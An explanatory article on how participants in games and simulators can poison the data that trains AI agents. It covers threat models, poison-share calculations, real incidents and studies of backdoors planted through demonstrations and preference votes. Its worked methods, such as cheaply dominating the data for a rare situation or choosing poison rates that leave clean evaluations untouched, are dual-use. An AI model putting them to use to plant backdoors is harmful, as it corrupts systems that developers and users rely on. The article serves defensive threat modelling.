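# Data poisoning by users of simulated environments that train AI agents

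## How activity in a simulated world becomes training data

Many AI agents learn in games, simulators and other interactive worlds, and much of what they learn there comes from people. Developers record how people play, what they say, which outcomes they approve of and what they build, and then train agents on the records. Anyone who takes part can therefore influence the trained agent slightly without access to the developer's computers. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately influences the training data so that the trained model fails or behaves as the attacker wants.

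A participant is a person who takes part in the environment, or an account or program acting for one. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial 3D games, taking in video frames and producing keystrokes and mouse movements. In LIGHT, a multi-player fantasy game from Facebook's AI researchers, everything is text. *I love your chain mail!* (2020) explains that the description of a room, the actions in it and the characters' speech form a single sequence, which the agent uses to choose its next move.

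An agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action from what it observes. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and the rule is stored in millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and any rewards from one session. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score that the developer computes from trajectories.

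### Three ways of learning from a session

In imitation learning the score measures how well the agent predicts what a person did. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) used to train the first SIMA agent. For each recorded step i, the network receives the observation oᵢ and gives every possible action a probability. Training then lowers the loss

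L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where aᵢ is the action the person took, π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of steps. The loss is high when the person's action looked unlikely to the network. Software works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly that way, and repeats. A trajectory that serves this purpose is a demonstration. The formula has no term for whether the action was sensible, so a foolish demonstration pulls on the weights in the same way as a good one.

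Players' conversations can also become training data. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) released LIGHT as a free online game, paired each player with a chat model, and trained new models to pick the line that the player wrote next. They left the chat model's lines out of the training targets because they assumed that an engaged player answers well even when the model has just made a mistake.

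Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of the person's action. The agent tries things, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. People are often still involved. After learning by imitation, SIMA 2 went through reinforcement learning on tasks that each combined a starting game state, an instruction and a piece of code that checks for success. Contractors had proposed most of those tasks after exploring the game from random starting points, so people had largely chosen what the agent would practise.

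An agent can also learn offline, through reinforcement learning on other players' logs. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) reconstructed trajectories of human play from replays on Pokémon Showdown, a site where people battle each other.

Learning from feedback covers goals that nobody can write a checking program for. Feedback means ratings, labels or preferences that participants give and that serve as a training signal. The Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked at DeepMind in a simulated house called the Playhouse, where one player sets tasks and another carries them out. They first trained an agent by imitation. Raters then watched recordings and clicked wherever the agent had made progress or gone backwards, about 14 clicks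 per five-minute episode. A second network, the reward model, learned from the clicks to estimate a utility U, roughly how well things are going so far. A positive click counted as a preference for the later moment over the earlier one. The reward at each step was then the change in that estimate:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

where xₜ is everything observed up to step t. Reinforcement learning on this reward about doubled the agent's success rate on a scripted test of placing objects. A rater's influence here is indirect but wide, because the reward model applies what it learned from the clicks to episodes that no human ever rated. Most episodes had only one rater, so usually nobody was there to disagree.

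### Five routes from participant to model

| Route | What the participant supplies | How it reaches the weights | A documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Play for the agent to copy | Imitation of the recorded actions | SIMA 2: human gameplay makes up most of the training data (SIMA Team) |
| Rating | Marks, labels or preferences | A reward model, then reinforcement learning | Playhouse: 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes (Interactive Agents Team) |
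| Acting as partner or opponent | Behaviour the agent must respond to | Changes what the agent observes and which actions pay off | Playhouse: the agent trains against recordings of human task-setters (Interactive Agents Team) |
| Writing chat or help text | Conversation, instructions, answers | Lines to imitate, or text the agent reads while learning | LIGHT: players' replies in the public game (Shuster and colleagues) |
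| Building objects or levels | Places, items, rules | Shapes every later session in that place | LIGHT: a crowdsourced world of rooms, objects and characters |

The partner route is the easiest to overlook because the agent never copies the partner. In the Playhouse, the developers restored the starting layout of an old episode and replayed the human task-setter's recorded actions step by step while the agent acted freely. The recording became part of the agent's environment, so one odd or misleading set of instructions could recur in training each time the developers drew that episode.

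There is less evidence for the building route. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019) describes LIGHT, a world of 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters, and *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021) trained reinforcement-learning agents inside it. But that world came from a crowdsourcing project, not from members of the public building as they played. Astrocade, a platform for user-made games, comes closer. In *The Missing Link in World Models*, the company writes that its millions of logged play sessions would let it train agents to test new games, but this is a plan, and the company presents no trained agent.

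Help text can also pass through a model without changing its weights. Aura Guidance, an assistant for new players of the space game EVE Online, uses Google's Gemini model to relay knowledge from players' questions and answers. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes this as delivering the knowledge and does not claim that any model was trained on it. A false answer from a player could mislead a newcomer, but it would poison a model only if someone later trained one on it.

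### What developers state about using players' data

Both SIMA projects collected their training data under relatively controlled conditions. All the data for the first agent came from participants contracting with Google. For SIMA 2, paid participants gave informed consent and played under licensed agreements with the game makers. The developers knew whom they had hired and gave them tutorials before collecting any data.

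Public games give up that control in exchange for more data. In LIGHT, the researchers asked players on entry to agree to the use and public release of their game data, and 13,188 people had played by the time the researchers froze the dataset. Each utterance cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker, and the same number of player utterances improved the model more on conversations from the game. The data also carried the players' habits, though nobody was attacking the model. "Ur" was 93 times as frequent as in the crowdworkers' text, and "stab" was 8.5 times as frequent.

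Microsoft similarly trained Muse, a model that generates game visuals and controller actions, on recorded matches of the online game Bleeding Edge. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Muse*, the game records matches if the player accepts its licence agreement, and the training set contained more than a billion images and actions, equivalent to more than seven years of continuous play.

General Intuition, a company that trains agents on gameplay video, spun out of the clip-sharing service Medal in October 2025. The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents* puts Medal's output at roughly two billion clips a year. Medal states that the models use uploaded clips and controller overlays, including descriptions of actions such as "player moved forward", but not raw key presses. Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training* says the company may use clips and their metadata while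 the research setting is on. Players can opt out, and Medal promises that doing so removes their past data. The promise as worded covers the data, and removing a clip from a dataset is easier than removing its effect from a model already trained on it.

Some participants never deal with the developer. *NitroGen*, a game-playing model from NVIDIA and several universities, learned by behavioural cloning from 40,000 hours of public gameplay video across more than 1,000 games. Its developers looked for videos that show the player's gamepad on screen and read the button presses from that image. Whoever uploads such a video therefore supplies both the observations and the actions that the model learns from.

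Niantic's case differs because players of Pokémon Go supplied pictures of real streets, and the result is a map model rather than a policy. Niantic said that only optional scans of public places feed the model and that "merely walking around playing our games does not train an AI model," in a statement quoted by mxdwn Games. This corrected press reports in 2024 suggesting that all play did. Brian McClendon, chief technology officer of the spin-off Niantic Spatial, told Fortune (2026) that the company treats player data as high-quality ground truth for working with poorer datasets. The News International's *Pokémon Go uses you to train robots* reports that delivery robots from Coco Robotics now navigate by matching camera images against the scans. When Niantic announced the scanning feature, it promised not to tie scans to particular player accounts. That protects players' privacy, but it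 would also make a run of bad scans from one person hard to trace.

### What counts as data poisoning

Most bad data is accidental. The SIMA Team noticed that human players often ran out of time on tasks because of inattention, network delay or awkward controls. A log of such a session may look as bad as sabotage, even though nobody meant to mislead the model.

Cheating is deliberate, but it can harm the training data without being an attack on the agent. A player who runs aim-assistance software wants to win a match. If that match enters the training set, the agent may pick up inhuman aim. The same act would be poisoning if the player did it to change the agent.

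An attack on an agent that has finished training does not change its weights. For example, an opponent might win every time by using a manoeuvre that the agent handles badly. Another example is a one-off prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent built on a language model will read it, worded so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The effect ends with the session unless the developer logs the session and trains on it.

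Real cases can be hard to classify. Niantic rewarded scans with in-game items, and some players disliked being asked to film places such as children's playgrounds. SlashGear's *Pokémon Go Players Helped Train An AI Without Even Realizing It* reports that some Reddit users recommended making intentionally terrible scans. Such scans were not honest mistakes, but they were poisoning only if the players wanted to spoil the map rather than just collect the reward with little effort. A defender can't tell which from the scan file. The difference matters because only a poisoner has a reason to study how the screening works.

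### One session from start to finish

Suppose a studio runs a cooperative building game and wants to train a helper agent. The studio, players and numbers are invented, but the processing steps follow SIMA 2's fairly closely. Ana types instructions and Ben places the blocks. They are building a bridge across a river in a level that a third player, Chidi, designed.

The server logs 20 minutes of play at ten steps a second, for a total of 12,000 steps. Each step includes a video frame and Ben's key presses, and the log also includes Ana's messages. Ben controls the actions the agent will copy, Ana controls the words attached to them, and Chidi decided long before the session what both of them would see. If the game software on Ben's computer does the recording, a modified copy of that software could also falsify the log. Afterwards a fourth player, Dora, watches the recording and marks whether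 each instruction succeeded.

The studio's software then cuts the session into 80 short pieces, each with one instruction and the steps that followed it, and filters out 20 in which Ben stood idle or Dora marked a failure. The players can't change this code, but they can influence which pieces it keeps, Dora directly through her marks and Ben by producing work that looks competent. Developers also have a reason to keep such filters loose, because even poor sessions can teach a model something. When Shuster and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring LIGHT episodes, accuracy on their validation set fell slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%, and a stricter cut lowered it to 85.38%.

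The 60 surviving pieces join 600,000 others from 10,000 sessions. Training software shuffles them and draws batches of 256. One pass through the data takes about 2,344 batches, and around 60 of those include Ana and Ben's pieces, usually one per batch. The players can't change the draw, but the studio can triple the weight of bridge-building sessions if it wants a better bridge-builder, which also triples this pair's influence.

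Each batch then produces one small change to the weights. When a piece of the session appears in a batch, it supplies about 1/256 of the examples behind that change. The effect is probably negligible for common skills, since thousands of other players' examples push the weights the other way, but it can be larger for rare skills. Suppose Ben deliberately botched four pieces, all of them showing drawbridges. The poison rate, the share of training examples that an attacker controls, is then 1 in 10,000 counted by sessions, and 4 in 600,000 counted by pieces. But if only 40 pieces in the whole dataset show a drawbridge, Ben supplied a tenth of the agent's examples of them. Models can also learn less common features more slowly. Muse generated steady gameplay after 100,000 updates but needed a million to capture the game's less common flying mechanic.

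The studio may go on to train a reward model on Dora's marks and replay Ana's instructions to the new agent as practice. Then it releases the agent into the game as the next player's partner. LIGHT went through this loop. Models trained partly on 50,982 examples from the first round of public play talked to players while the researchers collected the next 180,010 examples.

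## Who might corrupt the data, and how much they control

A threat model is a written description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. For an environment that trains agents, it should also estimate how much of the training data each kind of attacker could supply. It needs to be this specific because nobody can test a defence against a general worry about trolls.

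The studio with the building game can begin with the five routes from participant to model, all of which are open because strangers play the game, give instructions, publish levels and rate recordings. For each kind of person who might misuse a route, the studio then writes down that person's aim, level of knowledge and budget.

An attacker may want to make the agent worse at most things, or to teach it one chosen behaviour, such as never finishing a drawbridge it is helping to build. The attacker may also want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Ordinary tests tend to reveal general damage, but a backdoor can go unnoticed until someone produces the trigger.

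An attacker may know only how to play, may also know that sessions train an agent, or may know how the studio screens those sessions. Where a game asks for consent, as LIGHT did on entry, the notice tells all players, including attackers, that their sessions train an agent. An attacker's budget includes hours and accounts as well as money.

### Six kinds of bad contributor

| Contributor | Likely aim | Knowledge | Budget |
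|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | None | How to play, sometimes barely | A few sessions |
| Troll | Amusement, usually through general damage | That the agent reacts to people | Spare evenings and an account or two |
| Cheater or bot operator | Winning or money, with damage as a side effect | How the game catches cheats | Programs that can play all day |
| Coordinated group | General damage or one chosen behaviour | Whatever its best-informed member knows | Many real people, often for a short time |
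| Dishonest paid contributor | Pay for little work, or occasionally sabotage | The instructions and some of the quality checks | Many paid hours under one name |
| Rival | One chosen failure, or a backdoor | Possibly as much about training as the developer | Money for accounts and labour |

Bot operators are the best studied of these, because they cost game companies money. In *Multimodal game bot detection using user behavioral characteristics*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016) examined data from a large online role-playing game and found that bots repeat the tasks associated with gold farming, which means collecting in-game currency or items to sell for real money. *Improved Mitigation of Cyber Threats in IIoT for Smart Cities* describes organised groups that farm gold systematically. These groups have no interest in AI agents, but a program that plays all day can fill a dataset with a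 single activity. Kang and colleagues' detector reached 96.06% accuracy when they checked it against the game company's list of banned accounts. Such a detector looks for repetitive, machine-like play, so it may well miss an attacker who plays by hand.

Some coordinated groups want to harm AI models. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty computer code. Owners can hide these links in their pages so that AI companies' web crawlers collect the code. The project's website states an intention to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An unnamed source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If that is right, a group like this may know a lot about how developers clean their data. Nobody has shown that the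 project damaged a model, and it targets web text rather than games, but it shows that people will organise to cause general damage without financial gain.

The evidence on paid contributors and rivals is much thinner, and their rows in the table rest mostly on reasoning. *Data poisoning for dummies no code no math*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists espionage for a company or state, ideological activism and personal grievance as reasons why someone who handles data might corrupt it. These motives are plausible, but the post doesn't establish how often anyone acts on them. It is clearer that a paid contributor can control an unusually large share of the data. If 20 contractors record a whole dataset, each supplies 5% of it on average, which a member of the public could hardly manage in a popular game. A rival without a contractor on the inside could try to supply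 a similar share through Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one attacker controls and presents as separate people.

### Four measures of control

People often say that an attacker "controls 1% of the data" without saying what they counted. It could be any of these:

- the share of accounts
- the share of sessions
- the share of steps
- the share of the data about one particular situation, such as one area, object or type of request

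The four can differ widely. Suppose 5,000 accounts produced the studio's 10,000 sessions, and one attacker ran 50 of the accounts. Each of those 50 played 20 five-minute sessions, while everyone else's sessions lasted 20 minutes. The game recorded ten steps a second. Honest players entered a flooded mine in a far corner of the map in only 20 sessions, for one minute each time. The attacker spent one minute there in every session.

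| What the studio counts | Attacker's | Total | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Steps | 3,000,000 | 111,000,000 | 2.7% |
| Steps in the flooded mine | 600,000 | 612,000 | 98% |

Which share matters depends partly on how the studio trains the agent. The behavioural-cloning loss averages over steps, so if the software draws steps evenly from the whole dataset, the attacker supplies 2.7% of what the agent imitates. If the software instead picks a session at random and then a step within it, the attacker supplies 10%, nearly four times as much. The studio may choose between these methods for reasons unrelated to security.

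The last row matters most for an attacker who wants one chosen behaviour. Almost all the recorded play in the mine comes from this one person, who can play well everywhere else. The corrupted minutes then make up only 0.54% of all recorded play, and a reviewer who watched 100 minutes chosen at random would expect to see about half a minute of them. The attacker still doesn't fully control the agent's behaviour in the mine, because the network also applies what it learned in similar places. If the game has plenty of honest play in flooded cellars, that will weaken the attacker's influence.

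The studio can work out in advance how cheap such control would be. If honest players have produced h steps in a situation, an attacker who wants a share p of the data about it must add

h × p / (1 − p)

steps. The mine has 12,000 honest steps. Half of the mine's data therefore costs 12,000 more, or 20 minutes of play, and nine-tenths costs 108,000, or three hours. Half of the whole dataset would cost 3,000 hours. A table of honest steps for each area, object and type of instruction would show the studio where it is most exposed, and the attractive targets are the rows with small numbers that still matter to players.

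A backdoor is the extreme case. Its trigger is a situation that the attacker creates, and if nobody else ever produces it, the attacker supplies 100% of the data about it, however small the other three shares are.

With these numbers, the studio can finish an entry in its threat model. The entry describes a rival that buys 50 accounts and pays for 83 hours of play. The rival knows that sessions train the helper agent but not how the studio screens them, and it wants the helper to abandon its partner in the flooded mine. An engineer can then simulate the attack using the shares in the table.

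### What has happened so far

The best-known incident involved Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours it was posting offensive messages. Peter Lee, corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" during Tay's first 24 hours. He admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*.

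Lee did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users asked Tay to repeat phrases and that Tay then added them to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated the phrases, the model didn't change and the incident wasn't data poisoning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay went from repeating offensive messages to writing its own. That may be a sign of learning, but a chatbot can also produce offensive replies because the current conversation is offensive. The incident is good evidence that a group will attack a public chatbot within a day, but much weaker evidence that the group poisoned Tay's training.

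In August 2022, Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The developers planned to train on users' conversations in large batches rather than continuously, which gave them time to look at the data first. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had three crowdworkers judge each message in an early sample. By majority vote, 31% of the human messages were bad. Of these, 42% (about 13% of all human messages) were rude or inappropriate, 35% were off topic or ignored the chatbot, and 21% were nonsensical or incorrect. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. A companion paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), gives the same proportions and introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for learning despite such users.

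A larger sample gave similar results. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labeled 33.6% of 7,172 human messages as bad and 10.3% as inappropriate. Xu, Ju and colleagues also divided 227,637 conversations into standard and adversarial, counting a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length. They call the split "relatively arbitrary", and it surely groups some people who were merely testing the chatbot with the trolls.

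Even so, their figures show real participants holding different shares of different things:

| What one counts | Share from adversarial conversations |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 26% |
| Human messages | 29% |
| Inappropriate human messages | about 66% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | about 19% |

The first two shares come from the published counts, and the last two from multiplying those counts by the published rates. The 66% is high partly because flagged messages made a conversation count as adversarial. The share of people is missing because, although Xu and colleagues write that about 30% of participants were adversarial, their classifier sorted conversations, and one person can have several.

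Users in adversarial conversations gave fewer ratings, but many of those ratings seem to have been honest. Crowdworkers agreed with 80.9% of these users' thumbs-up ratings, compared with 91.7% in standard conversations. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it fairly, so a studio that trains on feedback shouldn't assume that a user who trolls through one route will do so through all of them.

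Careless users did at least as much harm to the data as hostile ones. Even in the standard conversations, crowdworkers judged 24.6% of human messages to be bad. There were many more of these conversations, so they contained slightly more than half of all the bad messages. Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller version of the chatbot on everything that people had typed, and the share of its replies that an automatic judge scored as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. Trolls can't explain the whole drop, because the test scored replies in the chatbot's role, and people don't talk to a chatbot the way it should talk to them.

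In the closest case from a game, players also behaved badly without any sign of a plot. The racing series Forza long had computer-driven cars called Drivatars, which learned from players' driving data to imitate the people on one's friends list. Many of those people cut corners and rammed other cars, and the Drivatars learned to do the same. For the 2023 game, the developers "ripped it all out", as creative director Chris Esaki put it in Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won't Learn How To Drive* (2023), and instead used machine learning to make the cars drive as fast as possible. Rough players may not have been the only reason, since Game Industry Library's *How Forza rebuilt their Drivatar AI system* attributes the change to technical limits, including the old system's need for artificial speed adjustments to keep races close.

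In May 2026, players of Forza Horizon 6 began sharing clips of a Drivatar called "bowie knife99" that seemed to leave the racing line to hit other cars. Xboxdynasty's *Forza Horizon 6* (2026) said that Drivatars are based on real players' driving, but did not settle whether an extreme player or a quirk of the AI caused this one's behavior. According to Game Industry Library, however, the current Drivatars don't learn from human data and only borrow players' names and car designs. If that is right, the account's owner did not cause the behavior. A developer with no record of which sessions trained which agent could similarly blame the wrong person for an agent's behavior and ban them.

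No targeted data-poisoning attack on an agent through a game or simulator appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Both SIMA projects relied on people the developers had hired, so outsiders lacked the easiest ways to tamper with the data. A company that found a poisoned agent would also have little reason to announce it, and a working backdoor might never be discovered.

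## False demonstrations and false ratings

Nobody has publicly confirmed a targeted attack through a game, so most of what defenders know comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. Many of these experiments cover the two most direct routes, in which a participant either demonstrates play for the agent to copy or rates the agent's behavior.

### Why a copying agent picks up false cues

A network trained by behavioural cloning can use anything in the observation that helps it predict the person's action. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this training takes no account of what caused the action. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) repeats their example of a car with an indicator light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of this car, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so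 a network can reach a low loss by learning to brake when the light is on. If that network drives the car, it won't brake, because only its own braking would switch the light on. A network that couldn't see the light would have had to learn when to brake from what was happening on the road.

The loss formula explains why. Suppose people met the same observation o on n(o) recorded steps and took action a on n(a, o) of them. The loss is lowest when

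π(a | o) = n(a, o) / n(o)

so the best possible copy reproduces the proportions in the data. Take 10,000 frames from a racing game in which the driver accelerates 46% of the time. An attacker adds a small mark to 230 of the frames, and picks only frames where the driver accelerated. Among frames with the mark, the driver now accelerates 230 times out of 230. A network that relied on the mark alone would accelerate whenever it appeared, even in front of a wall, although every action in the dataset was right for its frame. A real network weighs the mark against everything else on the screen, so only an experiment can tell how often the mark wins.

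### Demonstrations with wrong actions

An attacker can record a wrong action (dirty-label poisoning) or add a cue to a right one (clean-label poisoning). The names come from classification, where each training example has a label. In a demonstration, the recorded action serves as the label. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a dirty-label example is obviously wrong to anyone who inspects it closely. That helps only if someone inspects it, and a handful of examples may be enough to poison an agent.

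Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested poisoned demonstrations on a real robot arm. They trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements to pick up a toy brick and put it on a black square. To 320 clean 15-second episodes, they added three (about 0.9% of all episodes) in which the instruction contained an extra word and the recorded actions held the arm in one fixed position. When the word appeared in an instruction, the arm completed none of 90 attempts. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as it did with the unpoisoned model. Each model had only 30 attempts without the word, so a modest drop in performance could have gone unnoticed.

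With the word present, a single poisoned episode cut success from the clean model's 27.8% to 6.7%. The unfamiliar word alone caused the rest of the fall from 50%.

Attackers can also make a robot perform specific actions instead of freezing. *AttackVLA* (2025) replaced the actions in a small share of demonstrations with a long sequence chosen by the attacker, which the robot then carried out when it met the cue.

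### Correct actions with an added cue

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) studied the clean-label version. They used Car Racing, a simple driving simulator with images of 96 by 96 pixels and five possible actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right and do nothing. The demonstrator was a program trained to drive by reinforcement learning. The researchers added a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, about a thousandth of the image, to some of the frames in which it accelerated. They did not change any of the recorded actions, and they trained a small neural network on the resulting data.

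Adding a solid-coloured patch to 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all frames, was enough for nearly complete control. The network then accelerated almost every time the patch appeared. The patch's appearance made some difference at this poison rate:

| Patch in training | Attack success rate, by frames | Mean reward without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 841 |
| Solid colour | 96.5% | 839 |
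| Fixed pattern of noise | 80.4% | 837 |

The clean network reached 30.8% because it often accelerated anyway. In a separate comparison, a patch that slightly shifted the colours underneath it reached 88.1%. Patches larger than about 5 by 5 pixels did no better than patches of that size.

The reward column is more worrying for a developer, because all three networks would pass a normal driving test. Reward stayed close to normal until the patch covered 70–80% of the acceleration frames, and it collapsed at 100%. The data then contained no example of accelerating without the patch, so the network had nothing to copy on an ordinary road. Other attacks may be easier to notice. According to *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), raising the poison rate in existing attacks on robot policies often lowers the robot's success rate on clean tasks.

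Kalra and colleagues also measured how much the backdoor harmed driving when the patch appeared on 100 steps per run. When they chose the steps at random, mean reward with the solid patch fell only from 833 to 795, since a burst of acceleration on a straight road does little harm. They then chose moments when the network put nearly all its probability on an action other than the one the patch triggers, which tends to mean that only one action is safe. Mean reward fell to −4,732, though with a large standard error of 1,179. With the noise patch, timing mattered less, and reward fell from 858 to 577. Because attacks with the same success rate can do very different amounts of harm, a studio should also measure the agent's task performance while the cue is present.

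The experiment used one simulator with five actions, and its demonstrator was probably more consistent than a crowd of human players. The attacker could also edit any frame in the dataset, a large advantage over a participant. A cue inside the game, such as an unusual outfit, tends to stay on screen while its wearer does many different things, so it stops correlating with any one action. A player who tampered with the recording software could add a mark frame by frame, but only to their own sessions. The experiment shows that a network will learn such a cue from correct play, but how easily a player could supply one is still unknown.

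### How one person's votes reach every user

A player who rates an agent seems to have less power than one who demonstrates, because the rater can't put actions into the data. But the rating can change how the agent treats everyone. In the usual method, a rater picks the better of two outputs, and a reward model learns to score the chosen one higher. Its loss on one vote is

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

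where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each vote pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(d), where d is the current gap in favour of the output that the rater chose. If the model already scores the better output two points higher, an honest vote pushes with a strength of 0.12 and a dishonest one with 0.88 the other way. About seven honest votes are then needed to cancel one lie.

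Honest ratings can cancel a false one only if they cover similar enough comparisons. When no honest rater has judged a situation, the reward model learns the false rating and passes it on to the agent, which the developer then gives to all players.

How a rater can poison the data also depends on what else they control. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attackers who flip votes on existing comparisons from those who add their own comparisons. A player who rates recordings chosen by the studio can only flip votes, while one who also gives the agent instructions can decide what the votes are about.

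Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an early version of the stronger attack. Their attacker was a hired annotator who wrote harmful requests containing a cue and voted for the more harmful reply. They simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 human comparisons. Poisoning 212 of these, or 0.5%, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy from 73.3% to 42.5% when the cue was present. Accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall, which makes such poisoning hard for defenders to detect. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) also describes reward models that favour an attacker's content while their evaluation scores look normal.

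The finished chat model was much harder to corrupt. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own replies and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose either. Rando and Tramèr generally needed to poison about 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive this stage, although 3% was enough for an attack on one narrow topic. They thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

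Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, gave their attacker even fewer powers, those of one ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the replies. The user prompts the chatbot so that it sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a correct one, then votes up the false answers, which turns them into training data. The researchers simulated this feedback, mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, and used them to train a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it with KTO, a method that uses up and down votes without a separate reward model.

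The researchers tested the result with two-choice questions that left out the attacker's prompt. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the question that other users would ask. The rate at which it chose false financial news rose from 34% to 80.7%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

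With two choices, 51% is about what random guessing would give, so the attack may have removed the model's disbelief without creating a firm belief. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model usually went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. The attack was also much weaker with DPO, another common training method. Hillel and colleagues report 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though they call DPO's effects comparable.

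Insecure code was the exception. The standard 200 examples led the model to write a known security flaw in 60% of its answers to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it can already do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If the same is true of game agents, false votes would be most dangerous when they reward bad habits the agent already shows occasionally. For instance, if the studio's helper sometimes walks away from a partner, a player could vote for those moments.

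A reward model can also learn a false cue from honest votes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reviews experiments on three robot-learning tasks in which reward models learned a coincidental pattern instead of the goal, even when trained on many comparisons. An attacker could therefore conceivably mount a clean-label attack on ratings by voting truthfully while making sure that some cue appears together with good outcomes.

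### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Rando and Tramèr suspected that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples, because in a small test, two rounds of training with 3% poison worked less well than one round with 5%. The second round repeated the same examples, so the test is weak evidence of what new ones would do.

Rando later took part in a far larger experiment that suggested the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a cue. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents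 made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still produced the false news 73% of the time.

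The likely reason is that clean examples do not contain the cue, so adding a thousand more does not weaken the agent's learned response to it. More honest play does dilute attacks that cause general damage without using a cue.

Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples needed varies between models. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor, which added a hidden command, never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but commonly worked with about 1,000 or more. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a threshold of 23 examples for a small fine-tuning task, and 15 or fewer for a larger model. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across model sizes or attack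 goals, and some backdoors that worked in small models failed in larger ones.

| Study | What the model did on cue | Poisoned examples that were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Froze a robot arm | 3 episodes |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Failed a small fine-tuned task | 23 examples |
| Souly and colleagues | Wrote gibberish | 250 documents |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Issued an extra command | About 1,000 conversations |
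| Rando and Tramèr | Gave harmful replies | About 2,100 comparisons |

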